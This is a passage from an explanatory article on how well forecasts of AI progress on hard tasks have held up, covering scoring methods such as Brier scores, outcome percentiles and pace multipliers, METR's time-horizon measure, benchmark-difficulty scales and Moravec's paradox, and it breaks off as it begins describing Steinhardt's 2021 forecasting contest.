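# Has AI progress on hard tasks matched what was predicted?

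## What is being compared, and how a prediction is scored

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have long predicted how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would master tasks that people find hard, such as contest mathematics, programming or scientific research. Some predicted a test score, others a date or a rate of growth, and a few reasoned from the computing power of brains. Enough time has now passed to compare many of these predictions with what happened.

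Two careful comparisons of this kind reached opposite results. In 2021 a research group at Berkeley paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the problems, but it solved 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set out a detailed scenario of AI progress, with many numbers that readers could check later. The team's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), put progress during 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the figure to between 70% and 90%.

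AI progress has been much faster than some predictions and slower than others. Neither comparison means much unless the reader knows who made the prediction, which task it covered, and how the gap between prediction and outcome was measured.

The accuracy of predictions about AI progress depended heavily on who made them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on past questions. The name comes from a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, whose organisers gave it to the most accurate 2% of participants (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His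 AI Progress Forecasts*). AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress.

A single team can hold more than one expectation. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and that their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. A pace of 65% therefore falls short of the team's most likely path, but would fall short of their median by less.

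The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the task. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. The median respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents' predictions were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks.

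### Benchmarks and prior estimates

FrontierMath, Cybench and MATH are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. This happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). Saturation makes predictions harder to check. Once the best score is 98%, further progress barely changes the score, and a forecaster who predicted far too little progress can look almost right.

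A prior estimate is a prediction that somebody recorded before anyone knew the result. For AI, most prior estimates take one of these forms:

- a score at a date, such as 12.7% on MATH by June 2022
- a date for a task, such as the year by which AI will have proved a famous theorem
- a growth rate, often as a doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate), which the forecaster extends into the future
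- an estimate from brain computation, in which the forecaster works out how much computing a brain does and asks when AI developers will be able to afford as much

The last of these starts from the least certain input, the brain's computing capacity. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of it span orders of magnitude, depending on what one measures and how.

A good forecaster gives a distribution rather than a single number, spreading 100% of the probability over all possible outcomes, which can be scores or dates. The median has half the probability on each side, and an 80% interval leaves 10% below and 10% above. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, drew forecasts from 17 people. Their combined forecast had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030 and a 7.3% chance of one after January 2070.

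### What makes an estimate testable

Most claims about the future of AI are too vague to score. Public debates "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts", according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts who now make such forecasts every month. Older predictions are even harder to score. Sarma and colleagues describe them as mostly informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking. They cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts'.

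An estimate is usable only if someone wrote it down before the outcome, which rules out a great deal. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse on MATH than the paid forecasters did. He had some evidence, because when the group released the benchmark, at least one person called it pointless on the grounds that the problems were so far beyond any AI system. But no researchers had registered forecasts, so the suspicion could not be confirmed.

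A prediction also needs a probability or a range. No outcome could disprove "AI will transform mathematics before long." Forecasts such as "a 20% chance by 2030" can be checked over a long run, and are wrong if the events keep happening or never happen.

A prediction also needs a rule for deciding what happened, and LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how much that rule can affect a forecast. The panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these seven famous mathematics problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. For AI to count as having substantially assisted, five expert mathematicians would have to agree that its part was original and important and that people could probably not have produced it without AI. The organisers left the meaning of "solve" to the Clay Institute,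 which requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute, read those rules and gave the 2027 deadline only 2%, because the two-year wait left almost no time. Mayland was more optimistic than most of the panel about 2030, giving 40% against a median of about 20%. Mayland also warned that a loosely worded question can lead to a hundred people "forecasting 100 different questions".

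Deadlines need the same precision. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the official result would have been far lower, even though AI would have been just as capable.

### Choosing the quotation after the event

If someone skips these steps and searches for old statements to compare with what happened, the result will depend on what they were looking for.

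In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half. That June the president of the Clay Institute said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. Both remarks appear in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), among the reasons panellists gave for their forecasts. The first solution that Todd records came in September 2026. A writer could quote the Clay president to show that experts never saw it coming, or Hassabis, whose year and a half ran out in July 2026, to show that AI companies overpromise.

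Formal forecasts offer the same temptation, because they differ so widely that some named and respected person will have been badly wrong whatever happens. A quarter of the experts in LEAP put the chance of an AI-assisted solution by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at about 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth said 95% and the bottom tenth said 10%.

This bias can arise even when the forecasters are good. If twenty people who judge their own uncertainty perfectly each give a 90% interval for a different benchmark, on average two of the twenty outcomes will still fall outside the intervals, one too high and one too low. Someone who remembers only one of those outcomes could conclude that AI outpaced the experts, if it was the high one, or that AI was overhyped, if it was the low one.

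The solution is to choose the predictions before looking at the outcomes, and then to count all of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does something close to this on its *Predictions* page, which lists 57 graded predictions across nine topics. Of these, 30 were hits, 8 were partial hits and 19 were misses, and many of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the timing. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It graded this a miss a year later, but the prediction came true after that. A full record includes such cases, though a one-year deadline counts predictions made too early as failures.

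### Outcome percentile

For forecasts of a quantity, the most useful single figure is the outcome percentile, the share of probability the forecaster placed below the actual result.

In an invented example, the forecast of a benchmark score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a median of 40 and an 80% interval from 30 to 50, and the actual score is 55. The 80% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the median. That distance is 10 points here, so one standard deviation is 10 ÷ 1.28, or about 7.8 points. The outcome is 15 points above the median, which is 15 ÷ 7.8 = 1.92 standard deviations. About 97% of the distribution lies below that score, so the outcome percentile is 97. The forecaster gave a score that high only about a 3% chance.

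A second forecaster might give the same median with an 80% interval from 20 to 60. The miss is again 15 points, but the standard deviation is twice as large, so the outcome falls at the 83rd percentile, which is unremarkable. This forecaster was no closer than the first, and the percentile is less extreme only because they expressed more uncertainty. Many people express too little. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, collected readers' 90% intervals for thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and concluded from the answers alone, before any could be graded, that the readers were probably overconfident.

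A single result at the 97th percentile is weak evidence against a forecaster, since even a perfect one gets a result that high about once in 33 questions. Over many separate questions, a good forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near 100, the forecaster keeps expecting too little. If they all fall near 50, the intervals were too wide. When the forecast is of a date, percentiles near 0 are the sign of expecting too little progress, because an event that comes sooner than expected has a low percentile.

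### Brier score

A yes-or-no question has no percentile of this kind. Forecasters score it with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. Lower is better, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Some publications add the squares for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all the figures.)

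Forecasters like the rule because it gives them no reason to exaggerate. If you believe the chance is *q* and state *p*, the score you should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what you state, and the second is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70% and states 70% has an expected score of 0.21. If they state 100% instead, their expected score rises to 0.30.

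An average score over many questions can be used to rank very different kinds of forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used Brier scores to compare language models with people on 464 questions. The mid-2025 models scored better than the general crowd but worse than the experts. However, a forecaster who always predicts slower progress than occurs can have the same average Brier score as one who always predicts faster progress, so another measure is also needed to tell whether AI has beaten expectations.

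### Pace multiplier

A scenario such as *AI 2027* gives a single path, without a probability distribution around it. The natural way to score it is with a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule.

Company valuations show how the pace multiplier is calculated. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, two months later. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. Dividing the predicted two months by the actual six gives a pace multiplier of about 0.33. An overall multiplier of 0.65 would mean that progress predicted to take two years takes about three.

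The result of this division can depend heavily on the scale. On MATH, the best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, so the forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 percentage points by the following June. AI gained 43.4, a pace multiplier of 7.5. But equal steps in percentage points may not be equal steps in ability. Todd admits to having overlooked this, and suggests that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Counted in doublings, the forecasters expected a gain of 0.88 and AI achieved 2.87, which lowers the multiplier to 3.3. AI beat the forecast on either scale, but by how much depends partly on which scale one prefers, so a pace multiplier reported without its scale deserves suspicion.

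### When several misses count as one

A single surprising outcome may be luck. Three look like proof, and sometimes they are much less than that.

Suppose a forecaster predicted scores on three benchmarks, and all three results landed above the 95th percentile of the forecast. If the scores were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have a 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, chance of seeing this, about one in 8,000. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single benchmark. Real scores are partly correlated, so the chance is between these two figures. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.7%, well over 100 times the figure for independent scores.

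Benchmark scores tend to rise together because one new model or better training method improves many of them at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a large tournament that began in 2022 underestimated AI on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Large language models produced all three surprises. The participants therefore badly misjudged language models, but the three errors aren't independent, so we can't multiply their improbabilities together to rule out chance.

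Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI companies can also make the same errors, because they share social networks and incentives. A hundred forecasters who have read the same few blog posts therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

Seven of the scenario's fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power. When the AI Futures Project took a simple average of all fifteen grades, it found that progress was at 75% of the predicted pace. The team preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, which lowered the result to between 58% and 66%. This choice explains much of the difference between calling progress "somewhat slow" and calling it "a third slower than predicted".

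### When an event comes early

In late summer 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, that he had worked out with the company's AI model Claude. The organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

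A proof in 2026 is consistent with the experts' forecast of "60% by 2040", which covers every year up to 2040. They considered the event more likely than not. If the proof counts as the event, their forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

The early date does count against the panel's 10% for 2027. On the panel's own figures, the proof has an outcome percentile below 10, which is early by any reading, though things with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. How much the proof should lower a reader's trust in the panel depends on the forecast it is compared with. A rival who had given 50% for 2027 thought the event five times as likely, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by five to one. If the rival had said 12%, the proof would favour the rival only slightly.

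The delay between a proof and its prize also affects the scores, as Mayland foresaw. The Clay Institute's two-year wait means that a proof from November 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028, and the one prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication. LEAP's 2027 question will therefore resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% will score 0.01, where 0 is perfect, while anyone who foresaw the proof and answered 90% will score 0.81. The institute has also yet to decide how to treat an AI-assisted proof, under rules that its president says date from "a pre-AI era". The Metaculus question is stricter in another way, since it requires an AI "operating independently", and Alpöge directed the search. Anyone who cites these forecasts as evidence about the speed of AI has to say whether they are scoring them against the proof or the award of the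 prize.

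## Deciding how hard a task is without looking at how AI does on it

To find out whether AI has done better than people predicted, we need the expected difficulty of a task, which is how hard people judged it to be for AI before any AI had done it. If "hard" meant "AI cannot do it yet", a task would stop being hard as soon as an AI system did it, so AI could never make progress on hard tasks.

Choosing a benchmark's questions can introduce the same circularity. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the makers of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, both filtered their questions against the best language models of the time. Suppose a model has an even chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 candidate questions, and the makers keep the 500 or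 so that it gets wrong, so that it scores 0% on the finished benchmark. If the same model takes the test again, it will get about 250 right, or 50%, without having improved. Real models answer more consistently, so the effect is smaller, but some of the early rise in scores on a filtered benchmark comes from the filtering.

To measure a task's difficulty independently of AI results, researchers have used experts' judgement, the share of people who succeed, and the time people take. They also infer difficulty from the scores of many AI systems, which is useful for other purposes.

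### Expert judgement and human success rates

Asking experts takes little effort, and it works even for tasks that nobody has done. But if we ask an expert how hard a task will be for AI, the answer is itself a forecast, the kind we want to test. Asking how hard the task is for people avoids that problem, though experts can misjudge people too. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues compared these estimates with the times of contractors they had hired and found the estimates too low, especially for the easiest tasks. Such errors make weak models, which can do only the easy tasks, look weaker than they were, so later progress looks faster than it was.

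Counting how many people succeed takes less guesswork, but people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals for up to eight hours per task. In the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The success rate had already fallen to 50% at tasks of about an hour and a half, even though people had time to work on much longer ones. Some lacked the right expertise or seemed to get bored. The payment scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up, since they could earn more by moving on to the next task.

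Success rates also saturate, as benchmarks do. They can't be used to tell which of two tasks is harder if every adult can do both or nobody has managed either.

### Human working time

Working time separates tasks over a much wider range. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, built its best-known measure on it. The time horizon of an AI system is the human working time of tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, worked in four steps:

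1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program could mark automatically. In one of the shortest, the person picks out which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). In one of the longest, they rewrite a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster (8 hours).
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average did the tasks against the clock. METR calls these people baseliners. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
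3. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people.
4. For each system, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the probability of success at any task length. The length at which it crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon.

The formula for the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the human working time of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the steepness. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of the task's length has the same effect, which is to divide the odds of success by e to the power *b*.

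Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, can serve as an illustration. METR's first estimates, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so at 27 minutes *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. From 27 minutes to 289 minutes is log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings. The steepness is therefore 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41, and each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings below the 50% horizon, which gives

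p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.919)) ≈ 0.71.

On this reconstruction, the model succeeds at about 71% of tasks that take a person one hour and 43% of tasks that take eight hours. Its success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. Its 50% horizon, the headline figure, is nearly five hours, while its 80% horizon is about half an hour. The first is almost eleven times the second, compared with four to six times for models in the original paper.

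A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so most of those outcomes depended on something other than length.

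### Problems with working time

METR later enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and called it Time Horizon 1.1. It included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in the whole collection had expert estimates instead of measured times. The times for the long tasks that matter most in rating the strongest models are therefore mostly expert judgement again.

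The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the collection. With the new tasks and new testing software, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed.

Better measurements of long tasks would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Without enough tasks that the best models fail, METR cannot set an upper limit on their time horizons. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

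METR's newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended ones. The lengths of the longer tasks are again estimates.

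It also matters whose time METR measures. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues timed both maintainers and outside contractors on real problems from one of METR's software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. Judged by the maintainer's time, it was among the easiest jobs, yet AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts. The contractor's time predicted that result much better, perhaps because the models, like the contractor, were new to the project. A time horizon is therefore a better guide to whether AI could replace a newcomer than to whether it could replace an experienced employee.

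If contractors were ten times slower on every task, all horizons would be ten times longer but would grow at the same rate. The real ratio varied. It was 16 for one five-minute problem and between 5 and 6 for a twenty-minute one, and the contractor's solution to the second was not good enough to use. These are only a few cases, but if the ratio shrinks as tasks get longer, it would change the measured rate of growth as well as the length of the horizons.

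Hard tasks also look shorter than they are, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts and the people who would have needed longest tend to give up. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes easy tasks look longer than they are.

### One person's time and a team's time

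METR measures how long a task takes one person working alone. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence), METR's Ajeya Cotra reports a colleague's proposal that the calendar time a large team would need might better track a task's intrinsic difficulty.

Long tasks can usually be split into shorter ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the result of the last, but a month of software work is much easier to divide. Cotra suspects that many large projects resemble a 100-question arithmetic test, which is 100 separate 30-second tasks. METR already doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task.

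Two projects might each take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year. The first consists of fifty independent modules of 40 hours each, so a team of fifty could finish it in a week. The second is a proof in which every step depends on the one before, so fifty people would finish it barely faster than one person. The projects are equally hard if we measure difficulty by how long one person would take, but the proof is up to fifty times harder if we measure by how long a team would take. An AI system that can reliably do 40-hour tasks has a good chance of completing the modules, but we don't know how likely it is to complete the proof.

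So far the two measures have been very similar, since METR's tasks ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours. If they diverge on longer tasks, solo horizons could start to grow much faster without a matching rise in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do. Cotra doubts that projects divide so cleanly, and guesses that splitting a six-month project among people who lack the overall picture might itself be a two-month task. Team time would also be even harder to measure than solo time, because somebody would have to hire the team.

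METR has also tried measuring difficulty in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and put the horizons of six AI models between $0 and $3,300. Most of the human effort went into ideas that did not work. A cost measure includes those hours, while the time horizon leaves out failed attempts.

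### Difficulty inferred from AI results

Exam designers often have to compare candidates who sat different papers. They use item response theory, which estimates every candidate's ability and every question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each estimate depends on the other, because a question is hard if only able candidates get it right, and candidates show their ability by answering hard questions correctly. With enough overlap between papers, only one set of relative abilities and difficulties fits the results well.

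Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, with models as the candidates and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The data cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI uses the same method, with rescaled numbers and continuously updated data, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability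 score for each model.

The method can compare models that no single benchmark could. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, and the best recent models would all score close to the maximum on WinoGrande. But if models of middling ability have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much the two benchmarks differ in difficulty.

The scale also corrects for the choice of benchmark, which can make the same gain in capability look small or large. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On WinoGrande, the formula gives them scores of 83% and 93%, a gap of 10 points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, it gives them 12% and 90%, a gap of 78 points.

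Such a scale can therefore be used to compare how much the best models gained in different years, even if every benchmark from the earlier year has since saturated. The fit doesn't use dates, so they can't build a trend into the scale. The comparison still depends on equal steps on the scale meaning equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. On this view, benchmark data may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much.

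The scale cannot provide an estimate of a benchmark's difficulty in advance, because it has no difficulty figure for the benchmark until AI systems have taken it. Suppose experts expect a new benchmark to last twenty years, but several ordinary models score 80% within a year. The fit will give the benchmark a low difficulty. Anyone who reads that figure later will conclude that AI solved an easy benchmark, because the figure doesn't show that the result surprised experts.

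When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, we can't tell from the scores whether it is slightly out of reach or far out of reach. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason. Adding new models to the data can also change the difficulty estimates.

Kwa and colleagues avoided this by setting each task's difficulty from the time humans take to complete it and estimating only the AI system's ability. The two approaches still agree fairly well about models, since the capability scores of Ho and colleagues account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. This agreement supports the ranking of models, but it is little evidence about whether any particular task is hard. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the approaches by inferring difficulty from models' results and converting it into human completion time, which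 saves the cost of new human studies. But these times depend on how AI performed, so they cannot serve as the prior estimate of difficulty either.

### Moravec's paradox

Measuring a task's difficulty by how people do on it relies on the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed nearly the opposite, which became known as Moravec's paradox. Computers could fairly easily reach adult standards on intelligence tests or at draughts, but were far from matching the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us although they are very complex. Abstract reasoning is recent, and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

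*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as areas where AI can fail at tasks people do quickly, and notes that AI can also quickly do some things that would take people extremely long. When METR applied its method to video understanding, it found little correlation between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it.

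Other examples do not fit, because AI systems became good at perception before abstract reasoning. During the 2010s they became good at recognising objects in photographs and transcribing speech, which both draw on the old, effortless kind of perception. Yet in August 2021 the best system solved only 6.9% of the competition problems in MATH.

METR's November 2026 tasks are also a problem for the evolutionary explanation. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither skill is ancient or effortless for people. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says instead that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Unlike the age of the human skills, this would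 explain why AI can solve very hard mathematics problems and still be poor at judging an essay.

The paradox also has a weakness as evidence, because people remember the surprising contrasts. They rarely mention that adding 7 and 5 is easy for both people and computers, or that neither has settled some famous conjectures. As with predictions, researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the set of tasks first and then scoring people and machines on all of it.

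### How far human and machine difficulty agree

Several groups have estimated task difficulty without using AI results, mostly for written tasks. On METR's original collection, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. Human working time is therefore a good guide to which software tasks will be hard for AI.

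The time a task takes people is a less good guide to how much harder one task is than another. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve instead of the straight line that METR's method assumes. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They add that it is unknown whether longer tasks than the present ones will follow the same pattern, and they cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted AI success poorly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related complaint about work inside AI companies.

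Results in mathematics are similar. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested in 2025 that the effort machines need might grow much faster with difficulty than the effort people need. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tested this on 50 problems from a website that records how soon after publication its users solve each one. It compared the five fastest human times for each problem with a total of 3,840 AI attempts. Models failed more often on the problems that took people longer, so the order of difficulty was broadly the same for both.

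Contrary to Gowers's suggestion, the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model generates) grew proportionally more slowly than the time people needed in 20 of the 25 model set-ups. For GPT-5.4, tokens rose as human time to the power 0.644, so a problem that took people ten times as long took the model only about 4.4 times as many tokens. However, Holmes and Schmitt could make this comparison only on problems that a model solved at least half the time, which leaves out the hardest problems, where Gowers's suggestion would matter most.

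AI can also fail at tasks people find very easy, even when human and AI difficulty agree on average. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and others reported that language models of that period made more errors on tasks that people found harder, but still made errors on even the easiest ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that might solve extremely hard college mathematics and still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

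They replaced the single scale with rubrics for 18 separate demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people believe. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more. In a well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Volume, the amount of work, has its own scale, so putting ten simple sums into one question raises the volume but not the demand for quantitative reasoning. Scoring volume separately addresses the same problem as the proposal to use team time.

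Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, a collection they call ADeLe. GPT-4o rated what each question demands, and its ratings closely matched those that five people had settled on together. The ratings do not depend on whether any AI system answers correctly. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding harder questions would lower its average score but not change that figure. The ratings also predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried.

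This makes demand ratings a promising source of prior estimates, since a researcher can rate a task before any system attempts it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses the scales for another purpose, to study AI systems' propensities, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do.

But ADeLe consists entirely of text, and most of its benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. Most of METR's original tasks also needed no vision, because models were better at text. The strongest evidence that the same things are hard for people and machines therefore comes from sets of tasks that leave out most of the skills Moravec had in mind.

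## Checking predictions of benchmark scores

Predictions of benchmark scores are among the easiest predictions about AI to check. The organisers of a forecast name a test and a date, then look up the best published score when that date comes. Since 2019 several groups have collected such forecasts from professional forecasters, AI researchers and interested readers.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

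In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley set up its contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 participants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH and MMLU test language models, and Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. The fourth uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measures how often a system still labels them correctly after an attacker slightly changes the pixels. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes over the four years, so the average participant could expect to earn about $20 per question.

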